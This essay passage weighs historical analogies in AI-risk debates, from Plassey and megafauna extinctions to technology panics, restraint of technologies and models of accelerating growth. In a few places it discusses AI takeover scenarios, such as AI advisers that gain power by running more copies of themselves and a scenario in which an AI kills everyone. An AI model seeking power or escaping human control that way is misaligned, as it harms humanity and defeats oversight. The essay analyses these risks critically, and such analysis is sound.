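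His readers raised a case that avoids the argument about disease. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the East India Company had about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against some 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. Clive had secretly arranged for the enemy commander, Mir Jafar, to hold back much of that army, and rewarded him with the throne. Within a decade the Company was collecting Bengal's taxes. Clive won without the help of an epidemic, but he needed Mir Jafar's betrayal and had earlier help from the British navy.

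These cases fit Kokotajlo's scenario of AI advisers much better than they fit a lone AI defeating humanity. The Tlaxcalans and Mir Jafar thought they were using a foreign force for their own ends. They lost control because it kept growing after the victory, with new ships, soldiers and money from abroad. An AI would need a similar way to grow, such as running more copies of itself on more computers. We can't learn from these conquests whether people would allow an AI to do that.

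None of this gives a probability, because three famous victories from one corner of Europe are an extreme case of selection on the outcome.

### Did people wipe out the large animals?

The other precedent, human dominance over other animals, doesn't depend on alliances. Humans became more capable than other animals, and many species are now extinct or survive only because people let them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, because the future of gorillas now depends on what humans do.

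The largest losses began about 50,000 years ago. At that time there were 57 known species of plant-eating mammals weighing a tonne or more, such as mammoths and giant ground sloths, and 11 are left. At least 161 species of large mammals disappeared, most of them before anyone farmed. The last ice age was ending during part of this period, so researchers have argued for decades about whether people or climate caused the extinctions.

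The pattern of losses points mainly to people as the cause. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans, lost the fewest species, while Australia and the Americas lost most of theirs after people arrived. Similar climate swings in earlier ice ages caused no comparable losses. Ground sloths on Caribbean islands outlived their mainland relatives by thousands of years and vanished only around the time people reached the islands. The genomes of 139 surviving large mammal species also contain signs of past declines, which match the spread of humans better than they match changes in climate.

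Direct evidence of hunting has been harder to find. Archaeologists have good evidence of hunting for only about five of the roughly 37 genera of large mammals that disappeared from North America. Two recent findings make hunting more plausible. In 2024 researchers analysed the bones of a small child who died in Montana about 12,800 years ago and estimated that mammoth made up roughly 40% of his mother's diet. A 2025 survey of early sites in southern South America found that people there ate mostly large animals that are now extinct. Hunting in Australia remains much less certain. A cut on the leg bone of a giant kangaroo had long served as evidence of butchery, but researchers who re-examined it in 2025 concluded that someone had cut the bone after it had dried out.

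Some researchers still argue that climate caused the extinctions. A 2021 analysis of radiocarbon dates from North America found that the numbers of large animals followed temperature, not the number of people. But it estimated populations from the dates, so it faces the same doubts as the disputed studies of Rapa Nui. DNA from Arctic soils suggests that mammoths declined as the ground became wetter and their food plants disappeared. On Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, mammoths survived until about 4,000 years ago, a few centuries before the earliest known traces of people there. Mammoths could clearly survive the end of the ice age in a place without people, but something other than people may have killed the last of them.

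The best overall explanation is that people were the main cause of the extinctions worldwide and that climate made some populations easier to destroy. A mammoth probably had one calf every few years, so if hunters killed even an extra few per cent of adults a year, the population could eventually die out without anyone intending it or even noticing.

The extinctions of large mammals show that a more capable species can destroy others as a side effect of getting what it wants. The extinction rate, however, depends almost entirely on which animals are counted. About 80% of plant-eating species over a tonne died out, but the 161 large species lost were only about 2% of all mammal species. Slow breeding and being worth hunting did more harm than any gap in intelligence. The least intelligent animals did not fare worst, since elephants and their relatives are clever and lost most of their species,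 while rats and mice spread around the world with us. Anyone using these extinctions to argue about AI would need to explain which of these animals people resemble.

### What happened to the other humans?

Neanderthals seem a closer comparison. They made tools, used fire and lived across Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans settling Europe. They had already survived many sudden climate swings, so climate alone is unlikely to have caused their extinction.

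Neanderthals were few and scattered. A 2024 genetic study lowered the estimate of their effective population size from about 3,400 to 2,400. The same year, geneticists who studied a late Neanderthal from a French cave found that his lineage had been isolated for about 50,000 years, although other Neanderthals lived nearby. Some computer simulations show that inbreeding and bad luck could have ended populations that small without any competition. Others produce a realistic disappearance only when modern humans compete with Neanderthals for food. The simulations can't settle whether competition was necessary, because their results depend on assumptions about birth rates and competition that nobody can check directly.

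Some Neanderthals also joined the newcomers. Ancient genomes published in 2024 indicate that the two groups interbred between about 50,500 and 43,500 years ago, and most people outside Africa still get 1 to 2% of their ancestry from Neanderthals. Some groups of modern humans died out too, including one that lived at Ranis, in Germany, about 45,000 years ago and has no living descendants. Like the lost Spanish expeditions, such groups are easy to forget because later arrivals succeeded.

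The evidence is even thinner for other human species. The small-bodied *Homo floresiensis* disappeared from the Indonesian island of Flores between about 60,000 and 50,000 years ago. A rainfall record from a stalagmite, published in December 2025, shows that the island had been drying out for some 15,000 years before that, and the small elephants they hunted were declining. The earliest firm evidence of modern humans at the cave where its remains were found is from about 46,000 years ago. Drought looks like a better explanation than competition, unless modern humans arrived earlier than the known evidence shows. Denisovans, relatives of the Neanderthals in Asia, left DNA in living people, but nobody knows when or why they died out.

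A reader asked Zach Freitas-Groff why his estimates of AI risk drew on extinct animals but left out other human species. The reader suggested that an AI might compete with people for the same resources, as modern humans did with Neanderthals, much more than people competed with mammoths. Freitas-Groff answered that he had looked into it and found it very unclear how often modern humans had wiped out other human species. He relied mainly on a 2020 paper by the palaeontologist Pasquale Raia and colleagues, who found that several human species had lost much of their suitable climate just before they disappeared. He also didn't count a species as extinct if it had merged into ours by interbreeding. Of about 18 species, that left only the Neanderthals as one that modern humans might have wiped out. This rate, about 6%, was close to his averages for other species, so he gave those animals more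 weight and left the humans out.

He was right that the evidence is too poor for a reliable figure. But 18 is the wrong total, because most of those species died out before modern humans existed. At least four other kinds of human were alive about 100,000 years ago: Neanderthals, Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo luzonensis*. If modern humans eliminated only the Neanderthals, the rate is one in four. If they were responsible for every disappearance, it is four in four, and if climate and interbreeding explain them all, it is zero.

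## Do stories of technology panics and backlashes hold up?

People who think the alarm about AI is mistaken cite stories of their own, about feared disasters that never happened. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo gave a casual version of this argument on a panel in December 2024, saying that people had at some point thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world.

The political scientist Mueller (2026) gives a more careful version in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, quoting prominent people who predicted catastrophe in print. After the First World War, a British prime minister said the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Just after the Second, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of all life was near, and the historian Arnold Toynbee expected a still worse war to follow. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international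 relations, wrote that the world was heading for an unavoidable nuclear war, but ten years later the Cold War was ending with almost no fighting.

Mueller adds that people who worry about AI have learned to hedge. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes a typical estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. If everyone is still alive in ten years, Mueller says, the alarmists can claim they were 90% right.

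Mueller has a point, since no single forecast of 10% can be proved wrong. But for the same reason, another decade without a disaster would do little to prove him right. His examples have problems too. Most are about war rather than inventions, and the prime minister was half right, because the next war killed more than 60 million people. Mueller also agrees with a New York Times editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If so, some of the disasters on his list may have been avoided partly because people were frightened enough to act.

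### What did the Luddites want?

"Luddite" now means someone with an irrational fear of machines. The original Luddites were skilled textile workers who broke machines in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1817. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) shows that their grievances differed by region.

In the Midlands, the Luddites were framework knitters, whose trade had used knitting machines for two centuries. They attacked the wide frames on which employers made cheap cloth to cut up and sew into shoddy stockings. They also objected to employers who hired workers without the legally required seven-year apprenticeship. According to History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites*, the first raids followed a broken wage agreement, and the raiders only removed small wires that the frames needed to run. The smashing began in March 1811. That December, the knitters were still negotiating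 with employers over pay and frame rents, partly through the Nottingham newspapers.

Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called frame-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". The knitters worked in scattered villages, mostly on rented frames, so a strike was hard to organise and easy to break, but smashing a frame was certain to stop work on it. Miners and weavers had used the same method for a century and sometimes won higher wages with it.

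The Yorkshire croppers come closer to the popular image. They trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with hand shears weighing 40 or 50 pounds, and the new shearing frame needed much less skill to do the same job. *Riotous Assemblies* (Randall, 2006) prints a letter threatening to send 300 men to destroy one owner's "detestable Shearing Frames". The croppers really were fighting a labour-saving machine, and they were right about what it would do to them. Petitioners in 1817 said that of 3,378 croppers in Yorkshire, 1,170 had no work and 1,445 worked only part-time. They had reason to exaggerate, but within a generation or so the trade had practically gone.

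Hobsbawm also argued that machine-breaking was less futile than its reputation suggests. The Luddites lost. The government sent 12,000 troops against them, and the movement faded as food became cheaper, foreign trade reopened and some employers made concessions. But in 1830 farm labourers across southern England destroyed threshing machines, and the machines did not return on anything like the old scale. Hobsbawm admitted that he couldn't tell how much of this was the labourers' doing. Some farmers also disliked the machines and had left them out for the rioters to smash.

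Hobsbawm and E. P. Thompson both set out to defend the early labour movement. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), Thompson wanted to rescue "the Luddite cropper" from "the enormous condescension of posterity". Such sympathy can make a riot look more strategic than it was, but here the rioters' choice of targets supports the historians' view that they acted strategically. In 1778–80, Lancashire crowds spared spinning machines small enough for a cottage and destroyed the larger ones that only a factory could use.

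The Luddites are a poor example of a false alarm. They said that certain machines, used in certain ways, would ruin their trades, and for the croppers this came true, whatever happened to workers' wages in general. They never predicted that machines would ruin humanity, so their story is relevant to fears that AI will take people's jobs but hardly at all to fears of extinction.

### Did Victorians think trains would harm them?

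The most colourful stories about early fears of railways are probably invented. The science writer Dionysius Lardner supposedly warned that passengers on fast trains would suffocate, but the quotation doesn't seem to appear in his writings. Bavarian doctors supposedly warned in 1835 that the speed of Germany's first steam railway would give passengers brain disease. Historians have searched the archives for the doctors' report and have not found it.

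Victorian doctors did worry about trains. In 1866 the surgeon John Eric Erichsen described people who walked away from crashes with no visible wound and later developed pain, weakness and memory loss. He blamed damage to the spinal cord. Herbert Page, a surgeon who worked for a railway company, answered in 1883 that fright alone could produce such symptoms. Page had an interest in saying so, since injured passengers were suing his employer, but later doctors mostly agreed with him that spinal damage was not the cause. The patients really were ill, though, and the dispute helped create the modern idea of psychological trauma.

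In the 1860s and 1870s newspapers also reported on "railway madmen", passengers who suddenly turned violent, and some doctors wrongly suspected that the jolting had injured their brains. But a passenger in a British compartment had no corridor to escape into and no way to call the guard, and in 1864 a robber murdered a banker in one. In 1868 Parliament required trains on longer runs to have a way for passengers to raise the alarm. After a runaway train killed about 80 people near Armagh in 1889, Parliament made automatic brakes compulsory on passenger trains.

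Victorians were right that trains were dangerous, though sometimes wrong about how trains would hurt them, and railways became safer partly because people complained. Electricity has a similar history. In 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died on Manhattan's overhead wires in front of a crowd, and the outcry helped force the wires underground. Guo could cite either as a technology that people feared too much, but nobody seems to have made a serious case that either would end the world.

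### Did the Ottoman sultans ban printing?

The story of Ottoman printing is used differently, to warn about the harm that fear of a technology can do. In the usual version, Sultan Bayezid II banned the printing press in the 1480s, his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and the empire fell behind Europe. You On AI Field Guide's *The Ottoman Printing Ban* presents it as the standard case of resistance to innovation.

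Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced the story of a ban to André Thevet, a French friar who wrote in 1584 that the sultans had forbidden the use of printed books on pain of death. Blair (2023), in a tribute to Schwartz, notes that Thevet offered no evidence. Nobody has found either decree. In the earliest surviving Ottoman decree about printed books, from 1588, Murad III ordered his officials to protect two European merchants who were selling printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish.

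Schwartz thinks Europeans invented the ban to explain why the Ottomans had not done as Europe did, and that later scholars kept asking the same question because they assumed print must transform any society. Pearse isn't fully persuaded in *Printing banned by Islam?* (2009), a blog post he later updated with long extracts from her article. When Ahmed III licensed a press in 1727, his decree treated printing as new to the empire's Muslims and excluded religious books. Pearse concludes that there had been a ban in practice, with or without a formal decree.

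Some earlier evidence supports him. The French traveller Nicolas de Nicolay, whose book came out before Thevet's, reported that Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal were printing in several languages in Constantinople but were not allowed to print in Turkish or Arabic. However, Luigi Marsigli, an Italian who knew the empire well in the late seventeenth century, denied that any ban existed. He said the Turks held back from printing to protect the livelihoods of some 90,000 copyists.

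The years after 1727, when the sultan allowed printing, are the better test of whether a ban had been the main obstacle. If it had been, printing should have spread quickly, but Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real beginning of printing in the empire's Turkish and Arabic-speaking lands to the nineteenth century. Weak demand and the copyists' interests probably mattered more than any decree. The authorities may well have restricted printing in Arabic script, but there is no good evidence that a frightened sultan outlawed the press, and even less that a ban held the empire back.

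### How often do alarms turn out to be false?

In 2024, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander objected to lists of false alarms on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, after reading an argument that AI would be safe because people once feared coffee and coffee proved safe. That conclusion requires knowing that needless alarm is more common than misplaced calm, but people were too calm about tobacco and leaded petrol. Alexander noticed the same flaw on his own side. Stuart Russell likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That story shows only that experts are sometimes wrong when they call something impossible.

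In one attempt at a proper count, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment for the European Environment Agency in 2013. They judged only four to be truly false, including the American scare over swine flu in 1976 and the one over the sweetener saccharin. Most of the others involved risks that were real or still in dispute. However, the agency favours precaution, and Hansen and Tickner counted an alarm as false only if a government had acted on it, which excludes a great many scares. Their study shows that critics call warnings false too readily, but four out of 88 isn't the rate at which alarms turn out to be false.

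The prediction of mass famine is a much better example for sceptics. CSIS recalls that in 1964 the New Republic announced an age of famine, and that writers in the early 1970s thought the Earth could not support four billion people. It now supports eight billion. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. He also said it was too late for any programme to prevent the deaths, so his defenders can't excuse the prediction by saying that new varieties of wheat and rice averted the disaster and that governments adopted them partly out of fear of famine. The alarm also did harm, because such fears were part of the reason India's government pressured or forced millions of people into sterilisation during the emergency of 1975–77.

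The ozone layer is the clearest example of an alarm that averted a disaster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases. The layer is slowly recovering. In a NASA simulation of a world without the agreement, two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. That figure comes from a model, but scientists have measured the chemistry behind it in the atmosphere.

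Specialists still argue about the year 2000 computer bug. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent at least $300 billion on repairs, by common estimates, and on 1 January almost nothing happened. Programmers say the repairs worked. Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin reply that countries like Italy did far less and also had few problems. That comparison is the best evidence available, but it isn't quite fair, because those countries often relied less on old custom-built software and received corrected programs from suppliers abroad. In one of the failures that did occur, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 of them received incorrect results from a test for Down's syndrome. The bug was real and large organisations had to fix it, but much of the spending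 was probably unnecessary.

Will Petillo's LessWrong post *Memetic Judo #1* offers a count that favours the other side. He considers only doomsday warnings that many relevant experts supported, and lists four. He rates the fear of overpopulation as false and the warnings about ozone, climate change and nuclear war as true but wholly or partly averted. He concludes that such warnings are usually right and that one should assume the same about AI. Petillo says he was working from memory. A bigger problem is that almost any failed prediction can be called "true but averted". Using that label requires evidence that the danger was real and that the response removed it, which scientists have for ozone but nobody has for nuclear war.

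### Why nobody can record a correct prediction of extinction

*Memetic Judo #1* also points out that a record of extinction predictions, like Kemp's list of states, could never include a success, because nobody would survive to write it down. If 100 planets each ran a 10% risk of extinction every century, about 35 would still have people after ten centuries, and on all 35 every past prediction of extinction would have been false. Their records would look the same if the risk had been zero, so an unbroken run of failed predictions is less reassuring than it sounds.

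Survival may still be slightly reassuring. If another 100 planets faced no risk, all of them would survive, so a survivor who knew nothing else might guess that their planet was one of the safe ones. Philosophers disagree about whether that reasoning is sound, because survivors could not have observed anything else.

The excuse that nobody would be left to record a success covers fewer predictions than people who worry about AI sometimes suppose. Morgenthau predicted a nuclear war and Ehrlich a famine, and plenty of people would probably have survived either to confirm it, so both failures count. Any prediction with a date also fails if the date passes without the event. Even where the excuse applies, it only removes one reason to doubt a warning and gives no reason to believe it.

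It also matters what a prediction was based on. *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026) begins with Wulfstan, the Archbishop of York, who preached in 1014, during the Viking invasions, that the world was nearing its end. The world did not end, though a Danish king took the English throne two years later. Wulfstan relied on scripture, as most prophets of the end have done, and their failures are weak evidence against a forecast based on experiments and trends. Fears that the relevant experts rejected are also weak evidence against AI risk. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider because he feared it would make a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists had already studied the question and found no danger. Many leading AI researchers do share the fear of AI, so the collider is not a good comparison, although those researchers could all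 be mistaken.

Nobody can score forecasts of extinction, so both sides have begun to score each other's forecasts of AI progress. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) mocks *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and others published in April 2025, because it called 2027 the most likely year and 2027 was six weeks away when he wrote. But 2027 was the year given for AI to reach human level, and in the passage Pinker quotes, the AI kills everyone in mid-2030. Alexander and others also thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive after 2027, as Pinker acknowledges, so its absence at the end of 2027 would be only weak evidence against them.

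Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, points out in reply that Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI systems would go on improving much, and they then improved enormously. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, concludes that people should listen to those who have been right about AI for ten years rather than those who have been wrong. This is a fair reason to distrust the sceptics' forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do. But Bregman compares the best forecasters on one side with some of the worst on the other, and someone can be right about how fast AI improves and still be wrong about whether it will kill anybody.

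### Have societies given up useful technologies?

The editorial that Mueller quotes also makes a historical claim, that people can restrain a dangerous technology if they choose to. The most famous example is Japan. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College, told how Portuguese travellers brought guns to Japan in 1543 and Japanese smiths soon learned to copy them. By the end of the century, he thought, Japan had more guns than any country in Europe. Then the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, restricted who could make guns and ordered fewer and fewer, and the samurai went back to the sword for more than two centuries. Perrin had nuclear weapons in mind and wanted to show that people could choose to abandon a weapon.

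Historians of Japan have found that the country never gave up the gun. The Tokugawa government controlled guns but didn't abolish them. Lords kept companies of gunners, and schools went on teaching marksmanship. The historian David Howell has shown that guns were common in farming villages, where people used them to scare or shoot the boar and deer that ate their crops. Samurai bought fewer guns mainly because the wars had stopped, and armies buy less equipment of all kinds in peacetime.

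Part of Perrin's story is true. Japanese guns changed little for two centuries while European ones improved a great deal, and rulers who feared rebellion were content with that. But the shoguns had no serious rival at home and no enemy nearby. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan began buying and copying modern weapons almost at once. If the case is relevant to AI at all, it suggests that restraint is easier for a government without competitors, and every government and company building AI now has competitors.

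Some examples are better documented. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace lists technologies that people could have pursued for profit or advantage but mostly haven't, such as human cloning and the genetic modification of babies. She stresses that this often happened without a treaty or any world authority. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, discusses many more cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022), including weapons that states planned or tested and then dropped.

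Nuclear weapons provide some of the strongest evidence of restraint. Only nine states have them, although more than twenty others considered or began building them and stopped. South Africa built six bombs and then took them apart. States gave up for reasons including cost, pressure from allies and protection by a nuclear power, so these cases show restraint under pressure more often than self-denial. Biological weapons are less encouraging. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned them and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

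One of Grace's examples shows that restraint can be a mistake. In the late 1970s, after some trial subjects fell ill, American regulators in effect banned vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. They lifted the ban only in the 2000s. The ban may have led to many deaths, though probably fewer than its length suggests, because researchers still hadn't produced a licensed vaccine more than fifteen years after it ended.

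That delay points to a general difficulty with lists like these. A technology that nobody built may have been dangerous and tempting, or it may have been difficult or unprofitable. Human cloning is unsafe and few people want it, so people give up little by holding back. AI already earns large sums, and companies and governments expect much more from it. The cases closest to AI would be technologies that rivals badly wanted, could afford and knew how to build, and these make up only a small part of either collection.

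Nobody can say how often restraint succeeds, because Grace and Maas looked for successes. This is selection on the outcome again. It leaves out the well-known failures to stop a technology, and it may also miss successes that left no record, such as projects that a committee quietly dropped. The well-documented cases still show that restraint can succeed, and they refute the common claim that if a technology is useful, somebody will always build it.

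## What do past economic transitions show about the speed of change?

Some people who expect AI to transform the world within decades rely on the long record of economic growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that the world economy's annual growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Another tenfold rise would bring it to 30%, at which rate the economy would double in less than three years. Sceptics also cite economic history, especially the decades factories took to make good use of electricity.

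### Two kinds of growth

An economy that grows by the same percentage every year grows exponentially. At 3% a year it doubles about every 23 years, however large it gets. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises as the economy gets larger. One equation covers both:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is the size of the economy, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is zero, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth keeps speeding up, and Y reaches infinity after this many years:

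1 / (B × current growth rate)

Suppose an economy is growing at 1% a year and B is 1. It doubles in 50 years, by which time it is growing at 2%. The next doubling takes 25 years and the one after that 12.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into the first 100 years. No real economy can do this, so the equation must stop holding before then.

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population. They jokingly predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that date.

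### Why might growth speed up?

The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in 1993. A larger population has more people to think of ideas, and any number of people can use the same idea, so its technology should improve faster. For most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer, and the extra people had more ideas. Using population estimates from one million BC to 1990, Kremer found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which means that B was about 1.

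He also compared five regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age: Eurasia with Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their original populations. A perfect match would happen by chance once in 120 tries. But the larger regions also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, so the number of thinkers may not have been the reason.

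In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson modelled economic history as a series of jumps in the growth rate. In his model, the economy doubled very roughly every 250,000 years under hunting, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Extrapolating from only these two jumps, he suggested that another might come within a century and bring a doubling time of days or weeks.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) returned to smooth acceleration but added chance, so that a plague or a war could set growth back for centuries. He fitted his model to estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BC to 2019. In one of his first 20 simulated histories, the economy took off before 3000 BC, while in others it still hadn't by AD 5000. He estimated B at about 0.55, and his median date for infinite output was 2047, give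 or take 16 years.

Recent growth has been too slow to fit that date. By the formula above, an economy due to reach infinity in 2047 with B at 0.55 should have been growing at more than 6% a year in 2019. World output had doubled since 2000, which is less than 4% a year. Roodman also reports that growth since 1990 has been slower than his model predicts, and that growth in the nineteenth century was faster. He interprets the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a forecast. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the explosion turned into a crash.

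Davidson, who worked with Roodman at the foundation Open Philanthropy, attributes the slowdown to falling birth rates. From about 1880, people in rich countries had fewer children as they grew richer, so more output no longer led to more people with ideas. Since 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady 2% or so. AI that could replace workers and researchers would restore the old feedback, because companies could spend their extra output on more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

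This argument requires AI to automate nearly everything. If machines did 99 essential tasks out of 100, the remaining one could still limit growth across the whole economy. Davidson thought that if AI could do every human job more cheaply, there was a more than one-in-three chance that growth would reach 30%. He also thought stagnation was quite possible this century. Economists in a survey he cites expected income per person to grow by about 2% a year until 2100, but the survey hadn't prompted them to think about AI.

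### Where do the ancient figures come from?

Garfinkel objected in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that nobody knows how fast the economy grew before modern times. Most people then lived close to subsistence, so economists estimate ancient output mainly by multiplying a guess at the population by a subsistence income. Roodman's starting figure of $1.6 billion for 10,000 BC, for example, is 4 million people multiplied by $400 per person.

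Many of the population figures come from one book, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Roodman quotes their assurance that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (Newberry, 2023) found that McEvedy and Jones based their estimate for the time before 10,000 BC partly on how densely gorillas live today. For later periods, they relied heavily on work that was already decades old.

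Kremer later used figures from the *Atlas*, as did HYDE, the database that Newberry considers the best available. The economist Brad De Long combined Kremer's population figures with modern income data to estimate world output, and Hanson relied mainly on De Long. When these studies agree, it is largely because they all draw on McEvedy and Jones. Garfinkel traced Kremer's numbers for the years from 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

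A modest error in these figures can reverse the conclusion. The *Atlas* gives 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. The United Nations has put the AD 1 figure at 300 million. The table changes only the AD 1 figure.

| Population in AD 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Yearly growth, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |
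| 300 million | 0.043% | 0.023% |

With the *Atlas* figure, growth sped up after AD 1. If the true population was half as large again, growth slowed down.

Garfinkel also fitted the growth equation to the standard population data, starting in 10,000 BC and adding later dates one at a time. Using data up to 1700, he estimated that B was between −0.2 and 0.5, so he couldn't rule out exponential growth (B = 0). When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was above zero for most of the period. But that result depended mostly on one data point, for 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began. Without it, he again found no clear acceleration until around the Industrial Revolution.

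Adding the modern data does make B clearly positive, but B would also be clearly positive if there had been no growth before 1700 and steady growth of 2% a year afterwards. A good fit to the whole record therefore can't show whether growth accelerated over ten thousand years or jumped once.

Garfinkel thought archaeological data was weak evidence against smooth acceleration. In several regions, radiocarbon dates suggest a burst of population growth around the time intensive farming began, followed by little growth or even decline. These studies estimate population by counting dated remains, the method that probably produced false declines on Rapa Nui. Garfinkel put the chance that the data was useless for this question at about one in three.

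### Does the objection defeat the argument?

In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had focused too much on whether B equals 1, since any value above zero still leads to infinity, only more slowly. Garfinkel accepted this. His range for B, −0.2 to 0.5, is consistent with both steady growth and substantial acceleration.

In the longest reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were probably too poor to use, but thought that discarding them should leave people uncertain, not convince them that growth came in jumps. A smooth curve needs fewer assumptions than three separate growth rates. The data also improve after 1500, and from then until the twentieth century they mostly show acceleration.

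Garfinkel answered that one transition lasting a few centuries would look the same. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also fed a population boom elsewhere after 1500, which could happen only once. He thought foragers, farmers and industrial societies grew for such different reasons that a single equation was unlikely to describe them all. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, a blog post that defends the acceleration argument, calls the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit".

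Garfinkel is right about the data, so 2047 and any other forecast date that depends on the number of people alive in 5000 BC deserve little weight. But a history of jumps isn't much more reassuring than a smooth curve because, as Davidson notes, anyone who thinks growth came in jumps would have to explain why there will be no more of them. The Industrial Revolution shows that growth can rise far above anything people had seen before, whatever the ancient figures were.

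Whether AI could cause another such rise depends mainly on how much human work it can replace and what would still limit growth, and ancient population figures provide almost no evidence about either.

### Did workers share in the gains?

Even if growth speeds up, workers may wait a long time to benefit. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in 2009 that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while wages adjusted for prices rose by only 12%. Owners of capital took much of the difference. Allen called this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in 1845. After 1840, wages grew faster than output per worker. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey uses this history to warn that automation can hurt workers for decades before it helps them.

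Other historians dispute the pause. Gregory Clark's 2005 wage series for English building workers shows larger gains that start earlier. Clark and Allen disagree mainly over the cost of living, and estimates of it depend on which prices a historian uses and how much of a family's budget went on each item.

In 2019, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf raised a different problem, with how historians estimate annual incomes. Records usually show what a man earned per day, and historians multiply that by an assumed number of working days, often 250. Humphries and Weisdorf instead collected the wages of men hired by the year, and found that their incomes had been growing since long before factories appeared. They concluded that people in the industrial period worked more days than historians had assumed.

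These findings are partly compatible. Daily wages could have stagnated while yearly incomes rose because people worked more days, which workers might not have considered progress. Men on yearly contracts may also be unrepresentative of other people, including the many women who lost their income when machines took over spinning.

If wages did stagnate, machines were not the only possible cause. Britain was at war with France for most of the period from 1793 to 1815, its population was growing fast, and tariffs kept bread expensive after 1815. The British case shows that average wages may lag behind output for decades, but not that automation always has this effect.

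The recovery in British wages after 1840 is harder to apply to AI than the period before it, because it happened in an economy that still needed huge numbers of workers. If AI could do nearly every job more cheaply than people, as in Davidson's scenario, employers would no longer need so many workers, and Britain's recovery would be a poor guide to what would happen to wages.

### How slowly did electricity spread?

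In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between improvements in AI itself, the products companies build with it, and the adoption of those products. They say adoption can go only as fast as people and organisations can change.

Their main historical support is Paul David's 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison's companies opened power stations in London and New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and they didn't supply more than half until about 1920. At first, owners often replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had given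 each machine its own motor and built single-storey factories where they could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

David wanted to explain why computers had not yet made the economy noticeably more productive. US productivity growth picked up from about 1995, as he would have expected, but faded within ten years.

Electrification is well documented, and it supports the claim that organisations can take decades to adapt to a useful technology, but it is only one case, and a slow one. Factory owners had to pay for new motors, wiring and sometimes whole buildings, while anyone with a phone could use ChatGPT within days of its release in 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a tool is different from relying on it. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, though it helped with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. That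 was a good answer at the time, but AI systems have improved so much since then that someone would need to measure their use again.

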